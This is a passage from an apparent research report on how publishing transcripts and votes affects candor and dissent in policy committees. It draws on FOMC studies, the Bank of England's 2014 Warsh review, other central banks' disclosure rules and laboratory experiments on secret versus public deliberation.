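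Other studies of the members' vocabulary suggest more scripting. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*, Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg compare the transcripts with the meeting summaries that the Fed had always published. The summaries are written for the public, so members who begin speaking for the public should sound more like them. After the change, the transcripts and summaries did become more alike, mostly because the members' speech changed. Members said "growth" and "inflation" more often and "think" much less. People often say "I think" to mark a view as provisional, so the drop in "think" may be a small sign of what Greenspan feared, although anyone reading from a prepared text would drop the phrase too. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020) report in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*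 that Acosta (2015) also found that members' word choices became more alike.

Gardner and Woolley also doubt that the fall in dissent found by Meade and Stasavage means much. They say disagreement with Greenspan was already low, the fall was small, new members were more moderate, and Greenspan may himself have sought more agreement.

*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) reports counts of Meade's codes. In the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, voting members objected aloud to Greenspan's proposal 48 times in 325 stated positions, or 15 percent. In the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997, they did so 27 times in 320, or 8 percent. That is only about two fewer objections every three meetings, but it is a drop of nearly half.

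The point about turnover is stronger. There are only seven governors, so the departure of one or two who often objected could explain much of the fall in governors' objections from 17 to 5.

### Pre-meetings

Greenspan predicted in 1993 that publicity would lead to "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions", after which members would arrive with their positions already settled. Swank and colleagues explain why this might happen. If a new rule opens the formal meeting to the public, members who want to avoid a visible split can agree on a decision privately first and then present a united front, so the public learns no more than before.

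Whether decisions suffer depends on who attends the pre-meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), an earlier and longer version of the argument, describes a committee of two governors who work in the same city and one regional president who works elsewhere. Suppose that changing the interest rate is right whenever at least two of the three have information in its favor, and that each member's information is right three times in four. The governors' information then conflicts in three cases out of eight, and in those cases the president's information should decide the matter.

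But the governors have met beforehand and don't want to disagree in public, so they both argue for leaving the rate alone and outnumber the president. In half of these cases the president's information favored the change, so the committee makes the wrong choice in three decisions out of sixteen. A closed meeting of all three would have avoided this. Publicity can therefore do more harm than secrecy when it pushes the discussion into a smaller group. If all three attend the pre-meeting, the result is the same as in a closed meeting.

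Swank and Visser (2007), in *Is Transparency to no avail?*, are less pessimistic. A member who thinks a private deal is bad enough can still oppose it in the formal meeting, which limits how bad a deal can be. But a pre-meeting has no voting rule, so prestige and seniority count for more there.

The best testimony that FOMC members held pre-meetings comes from Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, whose memoir Swank and colleagues quote. Meyer wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before FOMC meetings to make sure he had the votes. Later, Greenspan used the governors' Monday meeting, the day before the FOMC met, to tell them which way he was leaning. Meyer found the Monday discussion a "much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared presentations. The regional presidents did not take part. Recorded dissent fell more among governors than among presidents, as we would expect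 if governors were settling their differences in private.

| Dissent by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors, objections voiced | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents, objections voiced | 31 | 22 |
| Governors, formal votes against | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents, formal votes against | 19 | 11 |

The drop in dissent among governors also lasted. Calomiris and Mamaysky cite a count by Thornton and Wheelock in which governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of them after 1993. Regional presidents cast 72 in those twenty years. Swank and colleagues checked whether the committee had easier decisions to make after 1993, and it seems it did not. By their count, it changed the interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Seven of the ten changes were increases, some of which displeased the Clinton administration.

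In these counts, formal votes against the chairman fell by 63 percent and voiced dissents by 44 percent. Formal votes were already public, so the transcripts should not have affected them. Meade and Stasavage's own analysis found no change in formal votes, but the raw counts suggest that something else was also drawing the committee together. The declines are consistent with the pre-meeting theory, since governors who have settled a question privately will vote together as well as speak together. They are also consistent with the governors agreeing more.

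Meyer's account doesn't show that publicity caused the pre-meetings either, because he arrived three years after the change. Governors have always had plenty of opportunity to talk, whether or not transcripts were published. Alice Rivlin, the Fed's vice chair from 1996 to 1999, said in an interview for *In Their Own Words* (Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey, 2011) that governors talked over lunch, in the hallway and at a weekly briefing, so she already knew their views and went to FOMC meetings mainly to hear the regional presidents.

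Hansen and colleagues' results held up when the governors were excluded, so private talks at the Board can't be the main reason that newcomers withdrew from discussion. But that check can't rule out private talks as an explanation for changes among the governors themselves, whose dissent fell most.

### Disagreement and persuasion after 1993

Members continued to disagree once they knew the public would read the transcripts. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, argued for tighter policy because she was worried about inflation, then voted to leave the interest rate unchanged. Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, call this hidden dissent. They trained a language model on transcripts and votes from 1976 to 2018 to predict whether a member voted no, based on how the member's words differed from the chair's. A member's score is the predicted probability of a no vote,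 so someone who talks like a dissenter but votes yes scores high.

Hidden dissent rose when inflation was high and unemployment low, while actual votes showed no clear link to either. This suggests that the scores reflect real disagreement that votes don't show. Tsang and Yang report that the model correctly predicted 84 percent of votes in transcripts it had not seen. That figure is hard to interpret because 93 percent of all votes were yes, so always predicting yes would be more accurate on the raw record.

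Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted no before and after the change. He wanted a lower rate in October 1992 and a larger increase in March 1994, and both times he complained that the Fed was not acting systematically enough to be credible. He scored 0.82 the first time and 0.80 the second. One stubborn member proves little about the others. Typical scores have been lower in recent years, but Tsang and Yang do not estimate how much of that is due to publicity.

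Members also seem to have kept influencing one another. In *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025) extracted each speaker's policy position, emotional tone and collaborativeness from FOMC transcripts and modeled how members responded to one another. They found that members learned from each other during a meeting and influenced later meetings. Emotional tone had little effect on policy but strongly predicted who would dissent.

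Former members recall less persuasion within a single meeting. Most of those Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey interviewed said they arrived with their minds largely made up and hoped to persuade colleagues over several meetings. Blinder, vice chair from 1994 to 1996, said he could predict the vote at almost every meeting. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed, by contrast, came without a prepared text and sometimes changed his mind.

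Jordan's predecessor Hoskins, who left before the change, said that his own position was fixed in advance about 70 percent of the time. Members may also open up when a problem is hard enough. Donald Kohn, a later vice chair, recalled that people came with more open minds from 2008, when the Fed was running out of room to cut interest rates and had to try unusual measures. Members knew then that transcripts would come out five years later. These are memories, some nearly twenty years old, but they suggest that publicity was not the only cause of set speeches and fixed positions.

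### Whether the advice got worse

None of this shows whether policy got worse. To judge the advice itself, Iaryczower and colleagues fit a model of members' choices to 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made in 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. In the discussions, 22 percent of recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents.

A member counts as disagreeing with the chair if their proposed rates differ by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29 percent of the time before 1993, so the fall of about 10 points cut their disagreement by about a third. The 4-point fall for regional presidents may be too large an estimate, because the simple before-and-after estimates imply a fall closer to 2 points.

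These falls can't all be due to the transcripts. The average gap between the highest and lowest rates proposed at a meeting was 1.72 percentage points under Volcker and 0.21 under Greenspan, so a comparison that begins in 1970 partly compares one chairman's era with another's. Comparing governors with presidents is more informative, because both groups lived through the same events.

In the model, the economy at each meeting is either in a boom, when the right advice is a higher interest rate, or in a recession, when it is a lower one. Member $i$ has some private information $s_i$ about which it is, and recommends the higher rate when

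$$\Pr(\text{boom} \mid s_i) \;\ge\; \pi_i + \Delta_i R_i$$

The left side is how likely she thinks a boom is. On the right, $\pi_i$ is her policy preference, which is above one half if she fears recession more than inflation. The higher it is, the stronger the evidence of a boom she needs before she will recommend raising the rate. $\Delta_i$ is how much she cares about her reputation, and $R_i$ is how much better she expects to look to outsiders if she recommends the lower rate.

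Outsiders know that some members are experts, who always recognize the state of the economy and have no bias, and the other members want outsiders to think they are experts too. When meetings are secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so reputation affects a member's recommendation only if that recommendation might change the decision. Publishing transcripts makes reputation affect every recommendation.

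Iaryczower and colleagues have to separate the effects of information, preference and reputation on a member's behavior. They begin with patterns of agreement. If a member's advice changes with the economy as her colleagues' advice does, she is probably well informed. If her mistakes are mostly in one direction, she leans that way.

But a member's lean could come from her preferences or from concern for her reputation. The 1993 change helps separate the two, on the assumption that it altered what outsiders could see but not members' preferences or the quality of their information. If a member's lean shifted after 1993 by more than economic conditions explain, the model attributes the shift to reputation and the remaining lean to preference.

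By these estimates, the typical governor preferred lower rates than the typical regional president, was better informed, and cared more about reputation. Newcomers also cared more about reputation than experienced members did, which supports Hansen and colleagues' use of inexperience as a stand-in for career concerns.

Once their recommendations were going to become public, members hid their leanings to look like impartial experts. Presidents who liked high rates recommended them less readily, and governors who liked low rates became more willing to raise them. Members were less candid about their preferences, but the committee got better advice. Some members, especially presidents, also tried to look expert by going against what outsiders expected. This was a form of posturing, but the effect was generally smaller.

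Iaryczower and colleagues then estimate how often members would have given correct advice if the transcripts had been public throughout, or secret throughout. Members would have been right more often with public transcripts in recessions, but with secret ones in booms. They made more of their mistakes in recessions, when presidents in particular wanted to keep rates too high, so publicity helped most then by leading them to hide that preference. Weighting recessions and booms by how likely each was at the time, the paper finds that members would have given correct advice more often over the whole period with public transcripts. This comparison treats mistakes in booms and recessions as equally bad, so someone much more worried about inflation than unemployment might prefer secrecy.

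Publicity also had a drawback, because regional presidents seem to have tried to please audiences at home. Before the change, unemployment in a president's own region had no clear effect on whether they disagreed with the chair. Afterwards, the estimated chance that a typical president would disagree was 29 percent when regional unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and zero when it was 3.35 points above. Presidents from struggling regions had come to favor lower interest rates, which brought them closer to the chair. Simulated committees of seven presidents gave worse advice than simulated committees of seven governors, and publicity widened the gap.

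Confidence in the overall result depends on the model's assumptions, some of which look safer than others. The model treats each choice as one between a higher and a lower rate, which is crude, but in 86 percent of cases members were choosing between at most two staff options. It also assumes that outsiders saw only the decision before 1993, although the Fed was already publishing votes by name. Iaryczower and colleagues tried a version with formal votes and a penalty for dissenting, which explained the votes well. The model leaves out any extra preparation that publicity might encourage, so if anything it understates the case for publicity.

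A more serious problem is how the model identifies good advice. Whether there was a boom has to be estimated from economic conditions and the members' own recommendations. This assumes that, given the state of the economy, members decide independently. At the actual meetings, Greenspan made a proposal and the others responded to it. If they followed him into a mistake, their agreement could count in the model as evidence that he was right. Publicity is supposed to have increased this kind of agreement, so the method may count some conformity as accuracy.

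The model also attributes to reputation any change in members' leanings that its economic and personal variables don't explain. The Fed's first public announcements of rate changes, in 1994, could have altered members' recommendations too.

Even if the advice did improve, the decisions may not have, because they followed the chair's preferences so closely. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* examined transcripts from 1966 to 1990 and found that other members' preferences had only a weak effect, according to the University of Texas at Austin summary. Blinder told Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey that, for him, deliberating basically meant trying to persuade Greenspan. On a committee like that, better advice or less dissent changes little unless it changes the chair's mind. Meade and Stasavage suggested in an article excerpted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?*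 (2008) that publicity may have helped Greenspan's views dominate policy.

### What one committee can show

The FOMC's experience is strong evidence that a named transcript can change how experienced experts talk, even when they have secure positions and large staffs and the transcript won't be published for five years. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere, because most of the members were responding to one unusually dominant chairman. A committee with a weaker chair might lose less dissent, because members would have no single view to align with, or it might lose more of the dissent that mattered, because each objection would be more likely to change the outcome.

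The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because they all use the same transcripts and the same rule change, and several also use Meade's codes or her coding method. If something else affected the committee in 1993 and 1994, it could have biased all their results in the same way. Topic models and word counts can describe the change in finer detail, but the evidence still comes from one committee.

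The transcripts also record only what members said when they knew they were being recorded. If the governors moved an argument to Monday, Tuesday's transcript would look the same as if they had never disagreed. Nobody has a record of private conversations after 1993 that is comparable to the archive from before then.

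## Central banks that publish only part of a meeting or leave out names

The Fed eventually publishes everything its committee members say in a meeting, with their names. Other central banks publish only part of a meeting, or publish the arguments without names. The Bank of England designed its compromise after studying what had happened at the Fed.

### The Bank of England's two-day meeting

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets British interest rates. Five of its nine members are Bank officials. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside for at most two three-year terms. LSE's *Warsh review why too much transparency is a bad thing* reports that in March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the MPC did not publish transcripts as the Fed did. The Bank confirmed that staff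 taped the meetings to help write the minutes, then deleted the tapes.

The following month the Bank of England commissioned a review, which it announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014). It chose Kevin Warsh, who had been a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and had known that transcripts of his meetings there would one day be public. He listened to MPC recordings and interviewed current and recent members.

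Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, describes a meeting with two different halves. On the first afternoon, members discussed the economy topic by topic with only a short agenda. They proposed and tested explanations for puzzling data, dropped some, and seemed willing to accept criticism. The next morning, each member explained which interest rate they wanted. Most had made up their minds by then, and some chose data to suit their case.

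Warsh predicted that transcripts of the first day's open discussion would have a "chilling effect" and recommended that staff stop recording it. He thought transcripts of the second day carried much less risk, because members were already making prepared arguments. In his view, publishing them after some years would hold each member to account and discourage members from preparing less carefully in future, although he had found no such problem at the time. To make up for the lack of a first-day transcript, he wanted fuller minutes that set out the competing explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave each one.

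Greenspan's FOMC did the reverse. Its members gave prepared remarks on the economy and discussed the interest rate freely, so a rule copied from one committee to the other by subject would have protected the prepared remarks instead of the discussion. Warsh's distinction depends on whether members are answering one another, whatever the topic.

The first day also works like a pre-meeting that everyone attends. It gives members less reason to settle matters in smaller groups, the danger Swank and colleagues model, though members can still talk privately.

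Warsh's recollections of the FOMC suggest that a meeting's size also affects how much discussion stays in the room. He saw no attempt to avoid the transcripts, but with 19 participants and about 60 staff present, some discussion inevitably moved to smaller groups. About 15 people attended MPC meetings. A small meeting may therefore keep discussion in the room even without secrecy.

He agreed that transcripts had contributed to more prepared speeches and weaker debate at the Fed, but he also blamed members' growing deference to the chairman. He doubted the assumption, central to the work of Hansen and colleagues, that publicity's effect on members depends on their years of experience. He had seen newcomers' caution and eagerness to impress wear off quickly, after which some were comfortable breaking with the consensus and others were not. If he was right, comparing members twenty years apart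 in experience is a crude way to identify those who care most about their reputations.

### Why eight years

Warsh suggested publishing the transcripts after five to ten years. He wanted members to be able to change their minds as the economy moved through a business cycle, without being held to their earlier published views. British cycles had averaged about six years since 1955. But he also wanted the transcripts to come out while many members were still in public service or still concerned about their reputations. The average member had served about five years, and 40 percent had served at least that long.

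These aims conflict. The Bank chose an eight-year delay, according to The Independent. Outside members can serve for at most six years, so none will still hold the seat when the public reads what they said. The Bank gave up some accountability to protect members more, but it cannot be sure how much protection it gained, since Fed members changed their behavior even with a five-year delay.

Warsh advised against transcripts for two of the Bank's other committees, including the board of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises individual banks and insurers. Publishing the board's debates could destabilize a firm under discussion, so the secrecy protects third parties, whether or not it affects candor.

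The other was the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for unlikely events that could damage the whole financial system. Warsh pointed out that if its members do their job well, their worst fears will probably never come true. Readers of an old transcript would then have trouble telling a sound warning from a false alarm. Prat's theory strengthens Warsh's argument, because it implies that publishing advice is riskiest when outsiders can't see whether it was right.

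### What the British transcripts can reveal

The rule took effect in March 2015, according to LSE. The Bank of England's *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* lists the first batch of transcripts, which covers the meetings from March to December of that year. The Bank publishes the transcripts a year at a time, along with the main staff papers, and removes very little. It scheduled the 2017 batch for January 15, 2026, according to its news release, so the actual delay is eight to nearly nine years.

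Researchers can use these transcripts to study how members argued for their preferred interest rates, but not to run a before-and-after test like the one at the Fed, because the Bank routinely deleted its earlier tapes. They also can't tell whether a member raised a doubt on the first day and dropped it on the second, because the rule that protects the discussion also removes the evidence of it. Meade counted this kind of hidden disagreement at the Fed.

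Another problem with comparing the MPC's published minutes from before and after 2015 is that any change could reflect a new timetable. The Bank also planned to publish minutes on the day of each decision from August 2015, instead of two weeks later, and it asked the government to let it cut meetings from twelve a year to eight.

Votes are the only record that covers the whole period. The law that gave the MPC its powers, *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), requires the minutes to record how each member voted. The MPC has disagreed openly far more often than the FOMC. By late 2014, about half of its meetings had included at least one dissent, and its chairman, the governor, had been outvoted nine times since 1997. Neither Greenspan nor his successor as FOMC chairman, Ben Bernanke, was ever in the minority.

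Names on votes therefore don't prevent dissent, at least on a committee where everyone expects members to think for themselves. Because of that expectation, members may even gain from disagreeing, which would make some of the dissent posturing. The difference between the two committees could also come from the MPC's smaller size or its outside members, so it is weak evidence about the effect of names alone.

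Promptly publishing how each member voted can even make members more candid in public. In 2014, the MPC announced its decision at once but held back the votes for two weeks. Members who gave speeches in between had to obscure their own views, so Warsh wanted the votes published immediately.

### Arguments without names

Several central banks tell the public what members argued but not who argued it. They differ in how long they withhold the names and in whether they publish votes.

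| Central bank | What outsiders learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | A summary of the arguments after three weeks, with votes by name | Who said what, until the transcript appears five years later |
| Bank of England | Votes by name and a summary on the day, then a transcript of the final session after eight years | The exact words of the open discussion, permanently |
| European Central Bank | A summary of the arguments after about four weeks | Who said what, and how each member voted |
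| Reserve Bank of Australia | The number of votes on each side, then a summary of the arguments | Who said what, and who voted which way |
| Sweden's Riksbank | Each member's arguments and vote, within weeks | Anything members said to one another beforehand |

The Fed's minutes resemble a record published under the Chatham House Rule, but they are anonymous only until the transcript appears. The European Central Bank (ECB) is a better example of lasting anonymity. Its governing council consists of the heads of the euro area's national central banks and six executives. Until 2015 it kept its minutes internal and planned to release them after 30 years. Since then it has published an "account" of each monetary policy meeting, which describes the arguments and roughly how much support they had.

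Defenders of withholding ECB votes usually argue that publishing them would expose national governors to pressure at home to vote for their own country's interests. The Fed evidence gives this some support. Iaryczower and colleagues found that regional presidents' disagreement with the chair tracked unemployment in their own regions only after transcripts became public. But national governments may already know roughly what their governors think, and keeping votes secret also prevents the public from checking whether a governor gave in to pressure.

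Researchers can't yet tell whether the accounts changed what council members say to one another. The internal minutes from 2014 will stay closed until the mid-2040s, and even they are not a verbatim record. The accounts began with the new policy, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

The Reserve Bank of Australia reveals a little more about disagreement. Since 2025 its monetary policy board has announced how many members voted each way, but not who they were. In July 2025 it kept its interest rate unchanged by six votes to three. This practice resembles the earlier example of two advisers, where hiding the names removed most, but not all, of the reward for conforming.

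Leaving out names protects speakers only if outsiders can't guess who they are. On a nine-member board, a few speeches may identify the dissenters. A phrase such as "some members" in an ECB account could refer to any of more than twenty people. Because the Australian board did not publish its votes before 2025, outsiders can't calculate whether dissent has become more or less common since.

Sweden's Riksbank, by contrast, publishes minutes that report what each named member argued, while the members are still in office and setting interest rates. Their career concerns should be about as strong as they can be without a live broadcast. Yet Lars Svensson, a deputy governor from 2007 to 2013, repeatedly argued and voted for lower rates. He was already a distinguished academic economist, however, and theory predicts that people with established reputations will be the least affected. His record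 shows that a member can dissent even when the minutes give names, but not whether a less prominent member would have kept quiet.

Transparency rankings are little help in choosing among these arrangements. Only the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand scored higher than the Bank of England in 2014 on an index that Warsh reported. New Zealand's governor set interest rates alone at the time, so its high score did not reflect how openly a committee argued. The index measures what central banks publish, but it does not count transcripts or the quality of discussion.

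### The Federal Reserve under Warsh

Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 and quickly cut what it tells financial markets. The committee's statement after his first meeting, in June, was 132 words long, down from 341 in April, and gave no hint about future interest rates (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). The question session at the chairman's press conference has also shrunk from about 45 minutes to about 30, according to a report by a Chinese financial news service (Cailianshe 2026, *美联储重磅改革落地*).

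In October Warsh announced that the FOMC would still meet eight times a year, but that one meeting in 2027 would cover only long-term strategy, with no interest-rate vote or statement expected. He expects two such meetings in 2028. He explained that the committee needed time for big questions and that its schedule affects the quality of its deliberations (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The strategy meeting will take place in October 2027, and the year's last interest-rate decision will move up to November (Central Banking, *Fed designates October 2027 for its first 'strategy-only' meeting*, 2026).

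Most of the criticism concerns markets. George Pearkes, an investment strategist quoted by Rugaber, thinks less guidance could leave mortgage rates perhaps a quarter of a percentage point higher. The economist Stefan Gerlach expects modest effects, but warns in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (2026) that fewer decisions could make each one larger and markets more volatile. Former insiders also worry about how little the Fed now discloses, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* article.

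None of this directly changes who can learn what members say to one another. A central bank can stop hinting at its next move and still publish every word of its debates, or do the opposite. The Fed still publishes minutes, and it released the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026* (2026) on October 7.

There may be an indirect effect on candor, because members who have not publicly signaled their next move have less need to stay consistent. Madison gave this reason for closing the Constitutional Convention, and Warsh has argued that earlier guidance tied policymakers' hands when the time came to decide. But the shorter statement also gives the public fewer stated reasons to check against later events. In 2014 Warsh urged the Bank of England to publish about half a dozen paragraphs of explanation with every decision.

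The announced changes do not affect the transcript policy. Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reports that Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, was still calling for the Fed to release its transcripts sooner at the end of October. The policy could still be reviewed, since one of the five task forces Warsh announced in June is examining communications, according to Liu and Xu (2026) in *美联储主席宣布将减少议息频次*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

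Open disagreement has meanwhile increased. Warsh came in asking for a "good family fight". After two meetings, he had faced more dissents than any new chairman since 1970 (Burns 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*). The transcript rule was the same as under his predecessors, so something else must explain the rise, such as his invitation to argue or the difficulty of setting policy with inflation well above target. Dissents are formal votes, and the public will not be able to read what members said in the meetings until at least 2031.

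The strategy meetings are meant for the kind of open discussion that Warsh advised the Bank of England to leave unrecorded. If the Fed keeps its present practice, staff will publish full transcripts, with names, after five years. Newcomers might then hold back, as they did in policy discussions after 1993. But they might still speak more freely than at an ordinary meeting, because the chairman will have no interest-rate proposal for them to support or oppose.

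Releasing transcripts sooner, as Hetzel wants, would make members more accountable while they are still in office. It would also increase the risk Warsh identified in 2014, that members would stick to old positions because the public had just read them. Hetzel also wants earlier publication of the Tealbook, the staff's briefing on the economy and policy options. That would not expose anything a member had said, but Warsh worried that staff, too, might soften their advice if it came out quickly. He therefore recommended the same delay for their papers as for the transcripts.

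## Laboratory committees that deliberate in secret, in public or under threat of leaks

Laboratory experiments can measure what people withhold, which records of real meetings leave out. The experimenter gives each participant a piece of private information, so she can count how often people hide or misreport what they know and check whether this makes the group's decision worse.

Participants are usually candid when they can talk freely and no outsider is judging them, so an outside audience could reduce candor considerably. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) gave some groups common interests and others conflicting ones, and had them decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the voting rules led to quite different outcomes. When members could talk first, the differences shrank and decisions improved under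 every rule. Members consistently revealed private information in their messages, even though some had good reason to keep it to themselves.

### Two members and an observer

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, added the audience. They had 132 students in Zurich play 20 rounds of a guessing game in groups of three, with two students forming a committee and the third observing it. In each round the computer picked a red jar or a blue jar with equal probability, and the committee had to name the color. A round went as follows:

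1. Each member receives a ball. One member in four is well informed, meaning that her ball always matches the jar. The others draw from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls match, so their balls are right 55 percent of the time. Members know which kind they are, but not which kind their partner is.
2. Both members simultaneously send the message "red" or "blue", or send none.
3. They chat by computer for 90 seconds.
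4. They vote. The group's decision is red only if both vote red, and otherwise it is blue.
5. The observer learns the jar's true color and estimates the probability that each member is well informed.

A member's pay depended only on that estimate. If the observer put the probability at 30 percent, the member earned 60 points. The observer earned up to 100 points for accurate estimates, plus one to three points if the group chose correctly. Members therefore had career concerns but no direct stake in the decision.

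Fehrler and Hughes ran the game under three conditions. In the secret condition, the observer saw only the group's decision. In the public condition, she also saw the messages and chat as members wrote them, and each member's vote. In the votes-only condition, she saw each member's vote but none of the discussion. This is much like the FOMC's practice before 1993, when it published votes by name but kept its transcripts private.

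The theory predicts full candor in the secret condition. Both members share the reputation the decision earns, so they tell each other everything and follow whoever is well informed. They can be wrong only if neither is well informed, which happens 56 percent of the time. In those cases they are wrong 45 percent of the time, for an overall error rate of 25 percent.

In public, nobody wants to admit to being poorly informed. Members also have a reason to stick to their first message. A well-informed member never changes her mind, so the observer can infer that anyone who does is poorly informed. Suppose a poorly informed member has announced a blue ball and her partner announces a red one. She should now think red is 62 percent likely and blue 38 percent. If she stays with blue and blue turns out to be right, the observer will put her chance of being well informed at 38 percent. Staying therefore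 gives her an expected reputation of 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.14, while switching to red gives her zero. If all members vote for their own ball's color, the committee abandons the default of blue only when both balls are red. The predicted error rate is 11 percent when the jar is blue, 56 percent when it is red, and 34 percent overall.

| What happened | Secret | Votes only | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
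| Poorly informed members who hid or misreported their ball's color | 2.5% | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Well-informed members who hid or misreported their ball's color | 0% | 24.0% | 2.1% |
| Members who told their partner how well informed they were, truthfully or not | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| Claims to be well informed that were lies | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |
| Wrong decisions, blue jar | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
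| Wrong decisions, red jar | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong decisions, overall | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

Secret committees behaved almost exactly as predicted. In the public condition, half the members said nothing about how well informed they were, and four in five of the others claimed to be well informed. About half of these claims were lies. In one public chat, a member guessed that her partner would again claim to be well informed, and the partner replied, "You can really give up on the chat."

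Public committees also often failed to use what one member knew. When one member knew that the jar was red and the other had drawn a blue ball, secret committees always chose red, but public committees chose wrongly 45 percent of the time. When a partner claimed to be well informed and reported the other color, poorly informed members always changed their vote in secret, but only 47 percent of the time in public. Madison feared this kind of rigidity from a public convention. Some of the laboratory members' reluctance to switch was reasonable, though, because a partner's claim to know the answer was much less reliable in public.

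Overall, secret committees were right 73 percent of the time and public ones 67 percent. This modest gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A better comparison allows for the balls that members happened to draw. An earlier draft, Fehrler and Hughes (2015), calculates how often each set of committees would have been wrong if members had pooled everything they knew. Secret committees did 1 percentage point worse than this benchmark, votes-only committees 6 points worse and public committees 9 points worse.

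Publicity's effect on each kind of mistake is much clearer. Public committees were wrong about twice as often as secret ones when the jar was red, because they rarely agreed to abandon blue, and about half as often when it was blue. Both differences are statistically significant. Someone who thinks it much worse to change course wrongly than to miss a good change might therefore prefer publicity. Levy's model predicts instead that secrecy favors the status quo, but committee members in the model cannot talk to each other. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, members of secret committees could agree in the chat to vote together for red.

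Publicity also helped observers tell well-informed members from poorly informed ones. Observers gave the two groups average scores of 61 and 29 when committees deliberated in public, compared with 54 and 37 in secret. An organization that uses meetings to find out whom to trust would value this, even if the meetings produced worse decisions.

### Publishing only the votes

The votes-only condition produced almost the same pattern of mistakes as the public condition, although according to the theory it should have produced the same decisions as secrecy, because members could still tell each other everything in private. The reason for the mistakes was different from that in the public condition. Poorly informed members were mostly honest, but well-informed members lied about their ball's color 19 percent of the time and stayed silent another 5 percent.

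They seem to have been protecting their advantage. A well-informed member always votes correctly, so she stands out more if her partner votes wrongly, and the observer's score for her did not depend on whether the group decided correctly. But of the 26 students who were well informed in at least three rounds, 15 never lied.

This complicates the usual compromise of publishing votes by name and keeping the discussion private. Private discussion protects people who want to admit ignorance, but individual credit gives experts a reason to hoard what they know. The experiment exaggerates the incentive to hoard, since its members gained nothing from a correct decision and real experts usually care at least a little about the outcome. In Fehrler and Hughes's theory, a private pre-meeting before a public vote should recover everything lost to publicity, but in practice it recovered only part.

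### How far the students followed the theory

Students were more honest in public than the theory predicts. In theory, nothing they say about how well informed they are should be believable, but almost everyone who admitted to being poorly informed was telling the truth. About 31 percent of poorly informed members switched their vote after the first message, when in theory none should. Observers gave switchers more credit than they deserved, so in the most common case a switch cost a member only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average.

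Observers were also too generous overall, rating members as 36 to 42 percent likely to be well informed, depending on the condition, when the true figure was 25 percent. But they adjusted their estimates in the right direction for every clue they saw, so members were right to think that admitting ignorance would lower their score.

The theory also depends on members knowing how good their information is. If they don't, as in Visser and Swank's model, a member who changes her mind reveals nothing bad about herself. Fehrler and Hughes show that publicity then does no harm in their setting. So the experiment applies best to people who know their information is poor, such as a generalist on a technical panel.

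### Members who want a particular outcome

Publicity may improve decisions if members have a selfish interest in the outcome. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) reports a test of this with 216 students in Bologna. Committees of three chose blue or yellow by majority vote, without discussion. On average, half the members knew the right color and the rest had no information about it. Each member also had a favorite color, and anyone could abstain.

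Every member earned 10 points if the group chose correctly, and a bonus if it chose her favorite color. The bonus was 1 point in sessions with a weak bias and 14 in sessions with a strong one. She also earned points for voting correctly herself, which represented the reputation she would gain. This reward was 9 points under public voting but only 1 under secret voting, where outsiders would see only the totals and could not tell who had voted correctly.

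When bias was weak, public voting mainly led more uninformed participants to vote. Half of them abstained under secret voting, leaving the decision to those who were informed, but only 22 percent abstained under public voting. Overall, groups were right about 85 percent of the time under either rule. In the last five rounds, when participants had more experience, secret voting was clearly better, with groups right 89 percent of the time, against 77 percent under public voting.

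When bias was strong, public voting made informed members more honest. Those who knew that their favorite color was wrong voted for the right color 79 percent of the time under public voting and 41 percent under secret voting. Groups chose correctly 78 percent of the time in public and 66 percent in secret. An earlier version of the experiment, with 144 other students, found the same changes in how members voted.

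These results fit Iaryczower and colleagues' estimate that publicity improved advice at the Fed by leading members to hide their biases, and Fehrler and Hughes's finding that publicity makes people hide ignorance. An organizer choosing a rule should therefore ask whether members are more likely to be biased or uninformed, though many expert panels contain both.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma decided in advance how large the reward for looking competent would be, instead of letting observers decide. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond if an audience rewards correct votes nine times as much in public as in secret, but not whether real audiences do this.

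### Advisers and decision-makers who disagree

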